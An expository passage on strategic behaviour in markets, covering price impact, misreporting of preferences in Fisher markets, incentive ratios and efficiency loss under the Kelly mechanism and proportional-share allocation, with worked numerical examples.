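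Large traders also spread their trades over time. If one of three traders holds 90 shares and the others none, they would share the risk evenly by holding 30 each. A price-taker would sell 60 shares at once, but the large holder in this model sells 30 in the first round, 15 in the second and 7.5 in the third. The price stays at its competitive level throughout because buyers and sellers reduce their trades by the same factor. Price impact is also smaller in the early rounds, because anyone who absorbs an order can pass some of it on later. With three traders, each remaining round divides the price impact by four.

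Real orders look similar. Institutions on the New York exchange completed only about 20% of their trading, by value, within a single day, and more than half took at least four days. Investors would also trade this way if they were hiding what they know, since other traders may take a large sale as a sign that the asset is worth less. But Rostek and Weretka note that private information can explain only part of the price movement when the trade is publicly known in advance, such as when a company is about to join the S&P 500 share index. Prices still overshoot on the day of the trade and then partly reverse.

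### Estimating price impact

Trading firms usually estimate price impact from data without asking where it comes from. Most of their models split it into a permanent part and a temporary part. Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, write the price in period t as

p_t = w_t + β × D_t, where w_t = w_(t−1) + α × D_t

D_t is total purchases minus total sales in that period. The effect of α stays in the underlying price w permanently, while the effect of β lasts one period.

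Hossain and colleagues estimated both coefficients from trading between the Canadian and US dollars on Tuesday mornings in autumn 2025. The temporary coefficient was about seven times the permanent one, so about an eighth of the immediate price movement would last. The estimates are rough because the public data did not show completed trades. They approximated net demand by the gap between the volumes on offer to buy and to sell, and the temporary cost by the gap between buying and selling prices.

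The traders in Hossain and colleagues' model anticipate their own impact without knowing one another's plans. After each round, a trader uses the two equations to infer total demand from the prices, subtracts its own orders and adjusts its strategy. The researchers prove that if all traders do this, their strategies approach an equilibrium, with an error that depends on how well they estimate α and β.

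The coefficients in this model are fixed, but in a thin market they depend on the traders themselves. A change that affects all traders at once can therefore change price impact in ways that past data would not show. In *Market Power and Capital Constraints*, Wittwer and Allen apply an equilibrium model to Canadian government bond auctions, where a temporary policy exemption in 2020 and 2021 helped them estimate what capital constraints cost traders. In their model, looser constraints raise bond prices but also raise price impact, which makes the market less liquid. Rostek and Yoon (2025), in *Imperfect Competition in Financial Markets*, review how economists have extended such equilibrium models to markets without a central exchange.

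### Largeness in a Fisher market

A Fisher market has a simpler limit on influence, because a buyer can move prices only with its budget. Cole and Tao (2018), in *Large Market Games with Near Optimal Efficiency*, define the largeness of such a market as

L = total of all budgets / largest single budget

so the largest buyer has a fraction 1/L of the money. In their version of the market, buyers report their utility functions, truthfully or not, and a mechanism sets the competitive prices for those reports. They prove that if one buyer switches from any report to the truth, no price rises by more than the largest budget. A price here means the price of a good's whole supply.

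The proof compares both reports with a market without the buyer. Adding the buyer increases total spending by its budget, so the sum of the prices rises by exactly that amount. If no price falls, no single price can rise by more than the budget. Each price under either report is then between its level without the buyer and that level plus the budget. Switching from one report to the other therefore changes each price by at most the budget.

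It remains to show that no price falls when a buyer enters. The reasoning is the same as for tâtonnement with gross substitutes. If some prices fell, take the good whose price fell by the largest percentage. The other buyers could afford more, and no substitute's price would have fallen by a larger percentage. They alone would therefore want more than the whole supply of this good, which is impossible.

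This argument needs the goods to be gross substitutes and buyers' utility to scale in proportion to their bundle. With complements it can fail badly. For example, suppose six buyers with 10 euros each are in a market for flour and yeast. Four want the two in equal amounts, one wants only yeast and the last wants only flour. If the last buyer falsely reports wanting only yeast, yeast costs 60 euros and flour is free, because there is more flour than the buyers can use. If the last buyer tells the truth, flour and yeast cost 30 euros each, so a buyer with only 10 euros can change the price of flour by 30 euros.

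When the limit holds, it caps price changes in euros, so how tight it is relative to a good's price depends on how many goods share the money. In a market with L = 100 and total budgets of 100 euros, nobody can move a price by more than 1 euro. That is 2% of the price if there are two goods at 50 euros each, but half the price if there are fifty goods at 2 euros each. A buyer with 1% of the money who spends it all on one of those fifty goods buys half the supply, and under the proportional-share rule would pay twice the posted price per unit for a little more. This is why Cole and Tao's theorem on lost value depends on the number of goods as well as on L.

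The number of buyers does not determine L. Suppose a thousand buyers have 50 euros each and one more has 50,000, so L = 2. If there are two goods and the small buyers split their money evenly between them, the large buyer can set the price of the first good at 75,000 euros by reporting that it wants only that good, or at 25,000 by reporting that it wants only the other. The difference equals its entire budget, the most that the lemma allows. Merging the thousand small buyers into one buyer with 50,000 euros would leave L at 2.

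## How a large buyer gains by misstating what it wants

The hazelnut company profits from its influence by buying less and keeping the money. A buyer in a Fisher market, where leftover money is useless, can gain only by changing what it appears to want. If it asks for less of its favourite good and more of a good it cares little about, the favourite becomes cheaper.

Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that temptations of this kind are general. When a finite number of people trade goods they own, no rule for dividing the goods can always reach an efficient allocation, leave everybody at least as well off as without trade, and make honest reporting everybody's best choice. Competitive prices meet the first two conditions, so in some economies somebody does better by misstating their demand. According to Nobel Prize (2018), the 1972 paper also introduced the notion of incentive compatibility, the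 property that participants do best by being honest.

Most of the studies below use the same version of the Fisher market as Cole and Tao. Buyers report their utility functions, which nobody can check, and a market maker sets the prices that would be competitive if those reports were true.

### A bakery and a brewery

*Incentive ratio* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two Cobb-Douglas buyers who each have half the money. They could be a bakery and a brewery with 50,000 euros each, in a market for a year's supply of barley and wheat. The bakery's utility puts a weight of 1/4 on barley and 3/4 on wheat, and the brewery's weights are the reverse.

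Price-taking Cobb-Douglas buyers divide their budgets according to their weights, so reporting a weight of 1/2 on barley has the same effect as putting half the budget on barley under the proportional-share rule. A buyer willing to lie about its weights can therefore split its budget any way it likes.

If the bakery and the brewery are both honest about what they want, the bakery spends 12,500 euros on barley and 37,500 on wheat, and gets a quarter of the barley and three quarters of the wheat. Its utility is 0.570, meaning it is as well off as it would be with 57% of each crop. In the example of Chen and colleagues, the bakery instead claims to want both crops equally, which moves 12,500 euros of its spending from wheat to barley. The price of barley rises and the price of wheat falls. The bakery's utility rises to 0.587, while the brewery's falls to 0.518.

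Equal weights are not the bakery's best lie. If it spends b on a crop and holds a share s of it, one more euro raises the amount it gets by a fraction (1 − s)/b, and this raises its utility by the crop's weight times that fraction. The bakery gains from moving money until this effect is the same for both crops, so its best split satisfies

spending on a crop ∝ weight × (1 − share of that crop)

A price-taker divides its budget among goods by its weights alone. A buyer who anticipates its effect on prices also discounts each good by the share of it that it already holds, as in the Kelly mechanism. When the bakery reports honestly, its last euro on barley benefits it three times as much as its last euro on wheat, so it gains by overstating its weight on barley. Its best report against an honest brewery puts a weight of 5/12, about 42%, on barley.

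| | Both honest | Bakery reports equal weights | Bakery's best report | Both anticipate prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's spending on barley | €12,500 | €25,000 | €20,833 | €18,301 |
| Price of all the barley | €50,000 | €62,500 | €58,333 | €50,000 |
| Price of all the wheat | €50,000 | €37,500 | €41,667 | €50,000 |
| Bakery's share of barley / wheat | 25% / 75% | 40% / 67% | 36% / 70% | 37% / 63% |
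| Bakery's utility | 0.570 | 0.587 | 0.592 | 0.553 |
| Brewery's utility | 0.570 | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.553 |

### When both buyers misreport

The brewery can play the same trick with wheat. Suppose each buyer puts a fraction s of its budget on the crop it wants less. The two distortions then cancel in the prices, which return to 50,000 euros each, and the bakery gets a fraction s of the barley and 1 − s of the wheat. Neither buyer wants to change its split if

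s / (1 − s) = (1/4 × (1 − s)) / (3/4 × s)

which gives (1 − s)² = 3s², and so s = 1/(1 + √3), about 36.6%. This is the market's only Nash equilibrium. Both buyers end up with a utility of 0.553, about 3% less than if both had been honest.

The case is a Prisoners' Dilemma. If the brewery is honest, the bakery gets 0.590 by using the 36.6% split and 0.570 by telling the truth. If the brewery uses the split, the bakery gets 0.553 by doing the same and 0.541 by telling the truth. Lying is better in both cases, but both buyers would prefer that neither lied. The prices give no sign of the problem, since they are the same as in the honest market. (The loss also depends on there being only one buyer of each kind, and it shrinks when there are many.)

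### Buyers with linear utility

*Nash Equilibria in Fisher Market* (Adsul, Babu and colleagues, 2010) studies the same game for linear utility. In its opening example, two buyers, here called Ana and Ben, have 10 euros each. Ana values all the apples at 10 and all the bread at 3, while Ben values the apples at 3 and the bread at 10. If both report their values honestly, each good costs 10 euros and each buyer gets all of their favourite.

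Now Ana claims that bread is worth three times as much to her as apples. The apples then cost 5 euros and the bread 15, because at those prices Ana would be equally willing to buy either if her claim were true. Ben still gets more for his money from bread, but his 10 euros buy only two thirds of it. Ana pays 5 euros for all the apples and 5 more for the remaining third of the bread. Her payoff rises from 10 to 11 and Ben's falls from 10 to 6.67.

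She could do slightly better by copying Ben's values exactly, which would give her 11.05 and him 6.50. If she went any further, Ben would start buying apples. Adsul and colleagues prove that in a two-buyer market each buyer's best equilibrium is the one in which it imitates the other.

Ben loses more than three times what Ana gains by lying, but the outcome is still Pareto efficient. Adsul and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium between two buyers with linear utility is efficient in this sense. Lying then has the same effect as changing the budgets, so it moves goods from one buyer to the other without the joint loss that the bakery and the brewery suffer. Adsul and colleagues also show that some equilibria in larger markets are inefficient.

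One buyer's lie may also benefit another buyer. In another of their examples, a buyer with 100 euros values all the bread at 9 and all the apples at 4, and competes with an apple lover and a bread lover who have 50 euros each. By exaggerating its interest in apples, the large buyer lowers the price of the bread from 138 to 120 euros and gains 4%. The honest bread lover gains 15%, and the apple lover loses 23%.

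The game between Ana and Ben also has an equilibrium in which both misreport what they want but get the same payoffs as if they had been honest. Each reports that the two goods are equally valuable, which matches the competitive prices of 10 and 10. If Ana tried to make apples cheaper, Ben would spend all his money on them, because he claims not to mind which good he gets, and the price would not fall. However, two identical reports don't show who likes apples. Adsul and colleagues assume that the market maker picks the division that maximizes the product of the buyers' true payoffs, which it could not do from the reports alone.

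### The most that one lie can bring

The incentive ratio for a given kind of market is the largest factor by which any buyer can increase its utility through misreporting while the other reports stay fixed. Ana multiplies her payoff by 1.105, and the bakery multiplies its payoff by 1.038. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is never more than 2 when the goods are gross substitutes for every buyer.

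Their argument works out what the liar's new bundle would have cost at the old prices, the ones that hold when it is honest.

1. Take the goods that did not get cheaper. The liar paid at most its budget for its amounts of these at the new prices, so at the old prices they would have cost no more than that.
2. Take the goods that did get cheaper. With gross substitutes, the other buyers spend at least as much on these goods as before, while the whole supply sells for less. The liar's spending on them must therefore have fallen by at least as much as their total price. Even at the old prices, its new amounts would then cost no more than it spent on these goods when honest, which was at most its budget.
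3. The whole new bundle would thus have cost at most twice the budget. Half of it was affordable when the buyer was honest, so half of it is worth no more than the honest bundle. With diminishing returns, the whole is worth at most twice as much as the half.

Ana's new bundle would have cost 13.33 euros at the old prices, so the argument limits her payoff to 13.33, and she gets 11.

The limit of 2 cannot be lower. Suppose a buyer has 1 euro in a market with 100 euros in total and two goods, A and B. She values all of B 99 times as much as all of A, while the other buyers value all of B 9,999 times as much as all of A. If she is honest, she spends her euro on the whole supply of A. If she claims to have the same preferences as the others, the price of A drops to 1 cent, and she gets all of it and still has 99 cents to spend on B. Her utility is then 1.98 times what it would be if she were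 honest, although she has only 1% of the money. She can do this because she is practically the only buyer of A.

For Cobb-Douglas buyers, Chen and colleagues lower the limit to e^(1/e), about 1.445. Spending r times as much on a good gets the buyer at most r times as much of it. If the good has weight α, the buyer can raise its spending on it by a factor of at most 1/α, by putting the whole budget there, which multiplies its utility by at most (1/α)^α. This bound is largest when α is 1/e, about 37%. Spreading the extra money over several goods does no better.

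To come close to the limit, the buyer has to spend much less on its other goods and still get nearly all of them. A buyer with 1 euro can do this against a rival with 100 euros who spends almost nothing on the second good. The buyer still gets 99% of that good for one cent, spends its other 99 cents on the contested good and multiplies its utility by 1.43.

The proof for gross substitutes does not apply to Leontief utility, but the limit is again 2. Chen and colleagues show that merging all the other buyers into one and discarding all but two of the goods never lowers the ratio, so they only have to examine markets with two buyers and two goods. Prices can move abruptly in such markets. In one of their examples, a buyer with 60 euros needs two parts of good A to one of good B, and a buyer with 30 euros needs one part of A to two of B. When both report honestly, all of A costs 90 euros and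 B is free. When the larger buyer claims to need five parts of A to four of B, A becomes free and all of B costs 90 euros. The larger buyer gains 25%, and the smaller one gets half as much as before.

Buyers gain nothing by misstating what they want when they all need the same good most, because that good alone then determines what everyone gets. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither Cobb-Douglas nor Leontief buyers gain by hiding part of their budgets.

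### Markets with no limit

With other kinds of utility, the gain has no limit. Chen and colleagues construct a market in which a large buyer badly needs eight ninths of one good and, beyond that point, values the two goods equally. A small buyer has 20 of the market's 100 euros and also values the goods equally. With honest reports, each good costs 50 euros. If the small buyer exaggerates its interest in the good that the large buyer needs, the large buyer spends all its money to keep its eight ninths and buys none of the other good, even though that good is now much cheaper. The small buyer gets all of the other good for 10 euros, and its utility is at least 2.5 times what it would be with an honest report. If the small buyer has 2 euros instead of 20, and the large buyer's needs are adjusted to match, the factor is at least 25.

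In *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, Polak (2018) finds that the incentive ratio has no upper limit for linear, Cobb-Douglas or Leontief utility when people trade goods they own instead of spending fixed budgets. But in the Leontief example, the participant submits the same report in both cases, and the gain comes entirely from comparing the worst of several competitive equilibria with a much better one. Polak grants that the gain in the linear example also comes more from the choice among equilibria than from strategy.

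The Cobb-Douglas example does involve a lie. One person owns all of the first good and wants both goods equally, and another owns all of the second good and puts only a small weight on the first. If the first owner claims to want only the first good, the second good becomes worthless, and an allocation that gives the first owner everything counts as an equilibrium. This is only because the second owner has zero utility without some of the first good, however much of the second they keep.

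Polak rules out such cases by assuming that everyone owns a little of every good and that someone wants each good. The limit for Cobb-Douglas buyers is then 1.445 again with two goods, and at most the number of goods with three or more. In an example with three goods, someone who owns 99% of the first good pretends to want to keep most of it. Its price rises from two thirds to three times the price of the second good, and the owner's utility rises by a factor of 1.50, which is above the Fisher limit but far below three. Unlike a buyer in a Fisher market, whose budget is fixed, an owner of goods can also raise the value of what they sell.

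### Size and coalitions

Chen and colleagues lower the limit of 2 for markets where goods are gross substitutes and utility scales in proportion to the bundle. In these markets, a buyer with a fraction e of all the money can multiply its utility by at most 2 − e. They explain that a buyer with a large budget already has plenty, so it has less room to improve.

On its own this result gives a misleading picture of who profits from lying. Take the bakery again, but let it have any fraction of the money, with everybody else honest and sharing the brewery's tastes:

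| Bakery's share of all budgets | Weight on barley in its best report (true weight 25%) | Gain over honesty | Limit on the gain from 2 − e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48.7% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 41.7% | 3.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 0.006% | 99% |

A bakery gains most when it has a middling share of the money. One with 90% already gets most of both crops, and one with 1% can hardly move the prices. The limit on the gain rises towards 2 for small budgets because a poor buyer may still dominate the market for a good that few others want, like the buyer who spent her only euro on good A.

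A measure based on shares of individual goods avoids this problem. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Strategic Behavior in Fisher Market Games*, prove that the gain also falls linearly as the buyer's largest share of any good falls. For a coalition of buyers who misreport together, the limit is

1 / (1 − the coalition's largest share of any good)

Twenty buyers who together never get more than a fifth of any good can therefore gain at most 25%. The bakery with 1% of the money gets about 3% of the wheat, so acting alone it could gain at most about 3%, whereas the limit based on its budget is 99%. If every buyer's share of every good shrinks towards zero, so does the gain.

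Coalitions that dominate a good can gain much more. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) covers a rule that picks the division with the largest product of utilities, which for divisible goods and linear utility gives the same result as a Fisher market with equal budgets. In a coalition of any size, at least one member ends up with no more than twice the utility they would get if the coalition reported honestly. But the coalition can concentrate the gains, so that one of its c members gets up to c + 1 times their honest utility.

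### Whether small gains keep buyers honest

Chen and colleagues see the small ratios as a reason to expect honesty. They argue that the extreme cases are rare and that a buyer needs to know everybody else's utility functions and budgets to find its best lie. Because this takes effort, they argue, a rational buyer with little to gain will not bother. Adsul and colleagues study the same kind of market but consider it highly unlikely that buyers will report their true values.

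The limits do little to settle this because, as Chen and colleagues point out in the 2016 paper, a ratio of 2 means only that an honest buyer gets at least half of what it could, and few companies would be content with that. The typical gain is more informative. In the 2022 paper they drew random budgets and tastes for 10, 20 or 30 buyers and up to 100 goods, tried a thousand random misreports in each market, and never found a gain above 15%. In some markets they found no profitable misreport.

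The simulations understate what a competent manipulator could gain, because their misreports are random, and with dozens of goods a random report will usually be far from the best one. Most buyers in the simulated markets are also small.

A buyer needs less information to gain by misstating what it wants when a market repeats. The bakery's rule, spending in proportion to weight × (1 − share), uses only its own tastes and the shares it received, so it doesn't need to know the brewery's tastes or budget. Suppose the bakery applies the rule each year to last year's shares while the brewery remains honest. Starting from the truthful 25%, it spends 50% of its budget on barley in the next year, then 37.5%, 43.8% and 40.6%, halving the distance to the best split of 41.7% each time.

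Li and Tang (2024) make the same point in *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* about linear buyers who bid directly for single items. Such a buyer can compute a profitable departure from proportional response using only its own values and the fraction of each item it bought last time.

The problem becomes much harder when each seller has many items. Li and Tang study online advertising, where advertisers divide their budgets among platforms, and software on each platform spends the money by bidding for many advertising slots at once. To find its best split, an advertiser would need to know its rivals' budgets and values. Its payoff can also rise, stay flat and rise again as it spends more, so small adjustments may not lead it to the best split. A simple rule is to move money until every platform yields the same value per euro, at which point proportional response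 also stops changing the split. Li and Tang prove that an advertiser that does this gets at least half of the best attainable utility, given what the others spend.

Their proof compares the rule with any other way of splitting the budget. On platforms where the other split spends no more than the rule does, it gets no more value, so these platforms together contribute at most the rule's total. On the remaining platforms, each euro yields at most as much as under the rule. Spending the whole budget at the rule's value per euro would give the rule's total, so these platforms also contribute at most that much. The other split therefore gets at most twice as much value as the rule.

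The actual shortfall may be much smaller. Li and Tang describe a market where two identical platforms each sell two slots. On each platform, an advertiser values one slot at 2 and the other at 1, and a rival with the opposite values spends 2 euros. If the advertiser spends between 1 and 4 euros on a platform, it gets all of its favourite slot and none of the other, so spending more within that range only raises the price it pays. If it has 8 euros, splitting them equally gives it a value of 4. Spending 1 euro on one platform and 7 on the other gives it 4.33, or 8% more.

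Li and Tang find the opposite for platforms. A platform can attract money by favouring some advertisers' bids over others. If the advertisers follow the simple rule, it can earn at most 5 times its revenue in the competitive equilibrium. The calculation is easy and requires little beyond the advertisers' budgets. Li and Tang therefore expect advertisers to keep to the rule and platforms to depart from competitive behaviour.

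## How much value is lost when everyone anticipates prices

The incentive ratio measures how much a single participant can gain. When everyone anticipates prices, the larger concern is how much of the attainable total value they lose together. The video and backup services that shared a link lost a sixth of it, and some markets lose more. Computer scientists measure the worst case with the price of anarchy, which is the best attainable total divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. If the price of anarchy is 4/3, participants always keep at least three quarters of the attainable total. Johari traces the measure to work on network routing by Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou.

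### Three quarters of the total in the Kelly mechanism

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that when users of the Kelly mechanism anticipate the price, they achieve at least 3/4 of the greatest possible total value. This holds for any two or more users whose values have diminishing returns.

The proof uses the fact that users who anticipate prices act like price-takers whose marginal value is lower by a fraction equal to their share of the link. Each user therefore has a discounted value function, with slope U′(d) × (1 − d/C) at d units. On the 30-unit link, the video service's discounted value is 6d − 0.1d² euros and the backup service's is 3d − 0.05d². Since each further unit adds less to these functions, exactly one division of the link maximises their sum, with 20 units for the video service and 10 for the backup service. The conditions for this maximum are also the conditions for a Nash equilibrium,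 so exactly one equilibrium exists.

Johari first uses the discounted values to get a quick bound of one half. A user's discounted value is never more than its true value and never less than half of it. On the 30-unit link, this gives a chain of inequalities:

1. The true total at the equilibrium, 150 euros, is at least the discounted total there, 105 euros.
2. The equilibrium maximises the discounted total, so 105 euros is at least the discounted total of the efficient division, 90 euros.
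3. Those 90 euros are at least half of the true total of the efficient division, 180 euros.

The same chain works for any set of users. It is too pessimistic, though, and the exact figure takes two more steps.

One step is to show that linear values are the worst case. Suppose a user's value function is concave, and replace it with its tangent line at the amount the user gets in equilibrium. The equilibrium and its total value don't change, because the line has the same value and slope as the curve at that point, and the equilibrium conditions depend only on marginal values there. Everywhere else the line lies on or above the curve, so the best attainable total can only rise, and the fraction of it that users get in equilibrium can only fall. If the line starts above zero, its starting value is part of both totals however the capacity is divided, so removing it lowers the fraction further.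 The user then has a constant value per unit.

The other step is to find the worst mix of linear users. Suppose the user with the highest value puts 1 euro on the whole link and gets a share s of it. Its marginal value times (1 − s) equals the price, so the price of the whole link is 1 − s. Any other user with a share t must then value the link at (1 − s)/(1 − t). This is lowest when t is tiny, so the total is smallest when the rest of the link goes to a very large number of very small users, each of whom values it at hardly more than 1 − s. The total is then

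s + (1 − s)²

which is lowest at s = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

In the worst case, then, one large user faces a crowd of small ones who value capacity half as much. The video and backup services come close to it if more backup services join, each valuing a unit at 3 euros:

| Number of backup services | Units for the video service | Price per unit | Total value | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
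| 1 | 20.0 | €2.00 | €150 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 18.0 | €2.40 | €144 | 20.0% |
| 10 | 15.7 | €2.86 | €137 | 23.8% |
| 100 | 15.1 | €2.99 | €135 | 24.9% |
| Limit | 15.0 | €3.00 | €135 | 25.0% |

The small services are practically price-takers, and together they push the price up to the 3 euros that a unit is worth to them. The video service stops at half the link because one more unit would cost it twice the price, or 6 euros. Competition among the small services raises the seller's revenue from 60 to 90 euros, but it also raises the loss from 17% to 25%. At the same time, the Herfindahl index of the users' shares falls from about 5,600 to about 2,500, so a lower index does not always mean a more efficient market.

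With only two linear users, the loss is

a × (1 − a) / (1 + a)

where a is the lower value divided by the higher one. The factor a/(1 + a) is the share of the link that goes to the wrong user, and 1 − a is the fraction of its value lost there. When the two values are close, much of the link is misplaced but little is lost on each unit. When they are far apart, the low-value user hardly gets anything. The worst case lies in between, at a = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, where the loss is about 17%. For the video service this means a rival that values a unit at 2.49 euros. The video service gets 21.2 units, and the total is 149 euros.

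When identical users anticipate prices, they pay less but no value is lost, because it does not matter which of them gets a unit. Five video services that each value a unit at 6 euros would get 6 units each at a price of 4.80 euros per unit. With two such services, the price would be 3 euros.

The seller can lose nearly all its revenue even when little of the total value is lost. If the backup service valued a unit at only 6 cents, revenue would drop from 180 euros to less than 2, while only 1% of the total value would be lost. For linear users, Johari finds that revenue is at least half that of a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins the whole link and pays the second-highest bid. That bid would be 90 euros if the backup service valued a unit at 3 euros.

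### Networks, random capacity and the seller

Traffic in a real network usually crosses several links. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove the same bound of 3/4 for networks if users bid separately for each link they want. Their argument also covers users who need several scarce resources at once, such as a factory that buys different raw materials. In Kelly's original proposal, each user instead submits a single bid for the whole network, and Bruce Hajek and Sichao Yang later showed that the loss can then be arbitrarily large.

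No equilibrium exists if a link in the network attracts only one bidder. Johari solves this problem by letting users request free capacity on links where nobody else bids.

The 3/4 bound also holds when nobody knows the capacity in advance. Suppose the link is equally likely to have 20 or 40 units. A bid buys a share of whatever capacity there is, so a user can work out the average value of each share over the two cases. This is equivalent to bidding for shares of a link with a capacity of one, and the average values have diminishing returns as before. Johari can therefore apply the bound to the expected total value. The proof does not cover uncertainty about the other users, because it uses an equilibrium in which, formally, everybody's values are common knowledge.

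The seller could also try to raise the price by advertising less capacity than it has. Johari shows that this never increases revenue when users have linear values, because revenue is then proportional to the advertised capacity. With nonlinear values, it would increase revenue if a 1% cut in advertised capacity raised the price by more than 1%.

### Other ways to set the price

Many suppliers can provide more if they are paid more. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis study a link that carries as much traffic as the bids pay for, at a price equal to the cost of carrying one more unit. They measure efficiency by the users' total value minus the cost of carrying the traffic. They prove that the loss is at most 6 − 4√2, or about 34%, if the marginal cost curve is convex, meaning that it never becomes less steep as traffic grows.

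The loss can be larger here because users may also buy too little in total. Suppose the marginal cost is 20 cents times the number of units already carried, and the video service is the only user. The efficient quantity is 30 units, which are worth 180 euros and cost 90. But the service pays the marginal cost of the last unit on every unit it uses, which is 6 euros a unit for 30 units and 3 euros a unit for 15, so it gains most by using 15. Net value falls from 90 euros to 67.50, a loss of a quarter, although no unit goes to the wrong user. When the marginal cost curve approaches a hard capacity limit, so that total quantity can hardly change, the worst loss falls back to 25%.

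Users could instead name the quantity they want and pay whatever price results, which economists call a Cournot model. *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2006) shows that the loss is at most 1/3 if marginal cost is a straight line, and that it can be arbitrarily large otherwise. This approach is practical in a network because each user names a quantity for every path it uses and needs to know only the price of the whole path.

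The worst case again has one large user and many small ones. If many small services on the link with the rising cost value a unit at 4 euros, the link carries 20 units in equilibrium at a price of 4 euros. The video service takes only 10 of them, because an 11th would cost it 4 euros and add 20 cents to the price of each of the other 10, for a total of 6 euros, which is all the unit is worth to it. The 20 units are worth 100 euros and cost 40, so the net value is 60 euros out of an attainable 90.

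### Whether a better rule exists

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms*, prove that no rule in a broad class can guarantee more than 3/4. In this class, each user submits one number, everybody pays the same price per unit, and users can express any demand at any price. The class also requires that a user's payoff have diminishing returns in its bid. All such rules divide the resource in proportion to the bids and differ only in the price they charge, and only the Kelly mechanism guarantees 3/4.

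The other rules do worse because their prices react more strongly to bids. In the Kelly mechanism, the price rises in proportion to total bids, and a user with half the resource pays twice the price for one more unit. If the price rose with the square of total bids, the same user would pay three times the price, so it would reduce its demand more and the guarantee would fall from 75% to about 66%. Rules whose prices react less strongly than Kelly's violate the condition on payoffs.

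Full efficiency is possible if the rule can charge each user a different price. Johari and Tsitsiklis adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism so that each user submits only one number. That number picks a value function from a fixed family, and the mechanism divides the resource as if the chosen functions were the true ones. Each user then pays the value that the others lose because it takes part. One number is enough because a user only has to convey its marginal value at the amount it receives. An efficient equilibrium always exists, and under further conditions every equilibrium is efficient. In the original mechanism, honesty is each user's best strategy whatever the others do, but that is no longer true when users submit only one number.

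When a mechanism must charge everyone the same price, equilibria in which participants submit whole demand or supply schedules can be very inefficient. Johari and Tsitsiklis conclude that restricting what participants can express in their bids may then improve the efficiency guarantee.

### Buyers with fixed budgets

The bounds so far add up values in money, but a Fisher market has no such common measure. *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, creates one by assuming that each user values the whole set of computers at 1. Each of the m users has linear utility and a budget of 1 to spread over the computers under the proportional-share rule. The benchmark is the largest possible sum of utilities, reached by giving each computer to whoever values it most. Without these assumptions about budgets and values, the loss has no limit, since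 a user with nearly all the money might have very little use for the computers.

An equilibrium exists if at least two users want each machine. Unlike in the Kelly mechanism, there may be several equilibria, which makes the worst case worse. Suppose two users share two machines, and each values its favourite at α and the other machine at 1 − α. In the obvious equilibrium, each divides its budget in proportion to its values. The loss follows the same formula as for two linear users of the Kelly mechanism, with a = (1 − α)/α, so it is at most about 17%. But if α is above about 0.854, there are also two lopsided equilibria.

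In one of the lopsided equilibria with α = 0.99 and a budget of 100 euros per user, the first user spends almost everything on machine 1, its favourite. The second user gets machine 2, which it prefers, for about 4 euros. It has no other use for the remaining 96 euros, so it bids them on machine 1 and gets 49% of a machine that is almost worthless to it. The sum of utilities is 1.50 out of an attainable 1.98. The loss approaches 25% as α approaches 1, and Feldman and colleagues prove that it never exceeds 25% for two users with equal budgets.

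The guarantee weakens as the number of users grows. Feldman and colleagues show that with m users, the worst equilibrium achieves a fraction of the optimum proportional to 1/√m. Their example has n machines, n specialists who each want a different machine, and n² generalists who value all machines equally. With n = 10, there are 110 users. Each machine receives 1 euro from its specialist and 10 euros in total from the generalists, so the specialist gets only 1/11 of the machine. Total utility is about 1.8, compared with 10 if each machine went entirely to its specialist.

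Individual users have a better guarantee, because no equilibrium leaves any of them worse off than an equal split of all the machines. With m users, each can always get 1/m of every machine by dividing its money among the machines in the same proportions as the others' total spending. Feldman and colleagues also prove that every user values its own bundle at least about 83% as much as anyone else's.

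### The shared-cluster simulations

Typical outcomes look much better than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 machines with 5 to 250 users who took turns switching to their best responses. The users' values were either independent random numbers or depended on how well a machine's strengths, such as its processor and memory, matched a user's needs. In both cases, the equilibrium achieved about 90% of the maximum total utility regardless of the number of users, and bids settled after about five rounds.

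The results were also fairly even, with the worst-off user having more than 60% of the utility of the best-off one. The allocation with the highest total utility often gave some users nothing.

In the runs with independent values, the equilibrium kept about 50% more value than a rule under which users bid in proportion to their values. In the other runs it kept about 30% more. This does not mean that anticipating prices is good for efficiency, because the rule ignores prices altogether, while a price-taker with linear utility would look for the machines that offer the most value per euro.

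When users moved small fixed amounts of money towards the machines with the best marginal return instead of calculating a best response, their bids failed to settle if there were fewer than 60 users, although the sum of utilities stabilised. Bids also had trouble settling when each user could bid on at most 5 or 20 machines and there were between one and two competitors per machine, though efficiency stayed high. At that level of competition, one user's switch between machines can upset another's plans, but with more competition it hardly matters.

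All users in the simulations had the same budget, so no user had more than a fifth of the money, even in the smallest market. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about a market with one dominant buyer, which is the worst case in the Kelly mechanism.

### Which benchmark the loss refers to

In the example with specialists and generalists, price anticipation causes none of the loss, because price-takers would reach the same allocation. All machines cost the same, so the generalists are content to spread their money evenly, and the specialists spend everything on their favourites. This allocation is a competitive equilibrium, so it is Pareto efficient by the first welfare theorem. It achieves only 18% of the benchmark value because the benchmark gives nothing to the 100 generalists, who hold most of the money.

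The lopsided equilibrium with two machines is a milder case. Price-takers would each get their favourite machine, so price anticipation causes the 24% loss. But the outcome is almost Pareto efficient, because the first user has almost nothing that the second would accept in exchange for its half of machine 1. Most of the loss comes from goods going to a user who gets less value from them. In the Kelly mechanism, the first user could have paid the second to give up its share.

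The simulations leave the same ambiguity because Feldman and colleagues compare the equilibrium with the greatest possible total value and with bidding in proportion to values, but not with the competitive equilibrium. Some of the missing 10% may therefore come from equal budgets rather than strategic bidding.

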